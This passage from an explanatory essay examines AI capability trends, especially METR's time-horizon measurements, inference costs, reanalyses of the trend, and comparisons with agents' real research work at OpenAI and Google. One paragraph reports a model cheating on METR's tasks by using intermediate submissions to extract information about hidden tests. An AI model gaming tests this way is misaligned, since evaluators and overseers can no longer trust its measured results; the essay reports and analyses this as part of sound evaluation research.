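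Redwood Research's measure is closer to what a customer would pay, but it may be too low because it counts only successes, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the cost per success doubles to about 6% of the human cost, not including the cost of checking which attempts worked. Including failures raised costs noticeably for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3 but changed them little for most others. Even so, models remain much cheaper than humans, at least on the self-contained software tasks that METR uses.

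High costs at launch also tend to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI warns that such figures may make small models look more capable than they are, because these models often do better on benchmarks than in other work.

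Some results depend on very high inference spending. The o3 preview's highest ARC-AGI-1 score did, and Redwood Research thinks gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad probably did too. A company can afford this for a mathematical proof it needs only once, but probably not for a service that answers millions of routine questions a day.

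## Whether the gains reach work that cannot be checked automatically

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the cheapest reliable one comes from a program. It can run tests on code or check a formal proof line by line in seconds. No program can check whether a legal brief will persuade a judge or whether a research plan is worth a year's work. People can judge these things, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

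Critics think the recent gains will stop at mathematics and programming, while supporters of scaling expect them to spread. Pretraining text includes legal briefs as well as code, so a lower loss should help with both, and a model that learned to check its work in mathematics might also check a brief. If models generalize as badly as Sutskever says, such habits will carry over poorly until someone finds a better way to train. Marcus expects models to keep doing best where a program can check the answers. The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning, but the models also had large pretraining runs and used long chains of thought, so the evidence can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other two.

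### Marcus's objection to the October proofs

When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus objected that the company had not disclosed its procedure, so nobody could tell how general the system was. If the system wrote thousands of candidate proofs for each problem and used the proof checker Lean to reject the wrong ones, that method would be of little use to a lawyer, who has no equivalent of Lean. If the model instead caught its own mistakes as it reasoned, the same ability might help with a contract.

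The figures that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer published soon afterwards did not show whether the gains reach work that cannot be checked automatically. OpenAI could test how general the system is by giving it problems that only experts can grade. For now, tests on other kinds of work, especially METR's, provide better evidence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. It can be written as

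p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. With a smaller β, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of H.

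A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, because a program has to score them. METR says its two-hour tasks are ones that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

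### The trend up to November 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table uses these results, except for the Claude Opus 4.6 figures, which come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
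|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 61 times GPT-4's, rather than the 25 times given earlier, so the ratio depends considerably on the choice of tasks. The uncertainty intervals also widened as models came close to finishing the suite. Of the 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. By May 2026, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

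METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. Cheating is a particular concern for reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which may teach a model to pass the check by any available means.

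METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. There was thus no sign of a slowdown on tasks that a program can score.

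### How well the trend survives reanalysis

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on one or two attempts or on a guess. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

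The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because it depends only on their ratios. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate, though, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

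Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours could require a much larger improvement. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in that period looks more impressive than it was.

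Forecasts need even more caution. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's results. The curves match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Naam's comparison with real work

None of these reanalyses tests whether METR's tasks resemble a working day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. He also estimates that the best models of September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes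 at Google.

OpenAI's figure comes from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for research tasks that agents completed without human help. Putting these rates into the logistic curve, using each band's geometric midpoint, gives a rough check on Naam's result.

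| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon in October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure for OpenAI is plausible. But the table also shows that measured progress depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. The 80% horizon hardly moved, while agents became about twice as likely to finish a task of two to four hours and the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

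Part of this comes from how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) warns that its 80% horizons aren't independent of its 50% ones, because two numbers determine the whole curve. Better results on long tasks flatten the curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model hasn't become worse at short tasks. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would be a much better guide.

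The gap remains at 50%, although some of OpenAI's October work probably used weaker models than Astra. A work week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an 18-fold gap would put real work about 15 months behind METR's tests.

For Google, Naam relies on the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google concludes in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. That supports Naam's general picture, though the speed of a whole research program depends on chips and on how long experiments take, as well as on the length of task a model can finish.

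### Impossible tasks, the index and Anthropic

One of three objections Naam considers is that some of the tasks at OpenAI and Google may have been impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher can easily ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or implement an idea that can't work. Impossible tasks matter most when measuring high success rates. If 20% of assignments were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed on only 80%, and its 80% horizon would not extend beyond the shortest tasks.

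The success rates above allow a rough estimate of how much impossible tasks shorten the horizon. If 15% of the October tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining ones would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark-based horizon of about 6.6 hours for the same model, which is still five times as long as 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it, and even then some would remain.

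Another objection is that Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than direct measurements of time horizons, and the index includes many tests that have nothing to do with long tasks. His 26.7 hours is also well past the point at which METR called its own results unreliable. Still, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours is consistent with a 50% horizon of about a work week, which METR's update reportedly gives for Astra, so the conversion is probably not far off. The 80% figures may have a deeper problem, since *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. If they are too high by that much, Naam's ratio of 33 falls to about 3.

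The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so OpenAI and Google would be the wrong companies to look at. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Outsiders can't check these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

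Even if Anthropic is ahead, that wouldn't explain the gap at the other two companies. Naam compared how the same models did on tests and at work, and a better model at Anthropic doesn't make OpenAI's model better at OpenAI's work. Anthropic's public models also score about the same as OpenAI's on the main indices. The objection matters more for his claim that forecasts of very rapid progress are wrong, because one company could produce that progress alone.

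### Why tests and work may give different horizons

Some of the gap probably comes from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, the same task would be rated as much shorter. A fix that takes a newcomer three hours might take one of those researchers 20 minutes. An agent with a three-hour horizon by METR's measure would then appear to have a 20-minute horizon by OpenAI's.

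The figures for unaided success also leave out work that agents finish with a little help. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher would probably still be pleased to save an afternoon by correcting an agent once. Agents were evidently useful on real work that they could not reliably do alone. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labor. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for technical help, and one team stopped holding them.

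OpenAI's figures could be wrong in either direction. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Researchers had also started giving agents harder and less routine work, which would hold down the success rate in each band even as the agents improved. METR's suite avoids this last problem because every model gets the same tasks.

Difficulty of checking is not the only reason agents fail at a task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code is fairly easy to test for whether it runs, how fast it is and whether its outputs are right. The agents' low success rate on it suggests that complexity and unfamiliar internal systems also hold them back.

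The divide also exists within programming. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be so confusing that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain it.

### Work that people have to judge

METR's November update includes some tasks that only people can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Critics would predict these results, since nobody can write a program that recognizes a good evaluation or a sound philosophical argument.

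But the models were improving at this work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, so the accounts differ on where the best models stand. The improvement is evidence against the claim that gains stop completely where automatic checking stops. However, some of the improvement may have come from the part of the job that can be checked automatically, because an evaluation also needs working code.

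Research planning shows less change. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August, although it had grown since January. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. This does not necessarily mean the agents are unable to plan research, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may enjoy planning experiments more than debugging them and so keep that work for themselves.

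Evidence from ordinary office work is mixed, since GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on business workflows but not on the broader test of 44 occupations. The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra's summaries are impressions of a single model, so they can't show whether models in general are getting better at writing.

METR says time horizons also grow exponentially in fields outside programming, though from different starting points. In a reply to readers quoted by Transformer, a critic of the METR graph doubts that this is independent support, because many of the human completion times in those fields are guesses, the tasks have similar problems with realism, and companies train their models heavily for all of these tests. The exponential growth may therefore reflect the kind of task that is easy to put into a benchmark.

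Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each score takes an expert's time, so samples are small, and the experts' standards may rise as they see better work. One remedy would be to have the same experts blindly grade work by old models, new models and people. If the newest models' evaluation designs and legal briefs got no better grades than those of models from two years earlier, the critics would have strong evidence that the gains do not carry over to such tasks.
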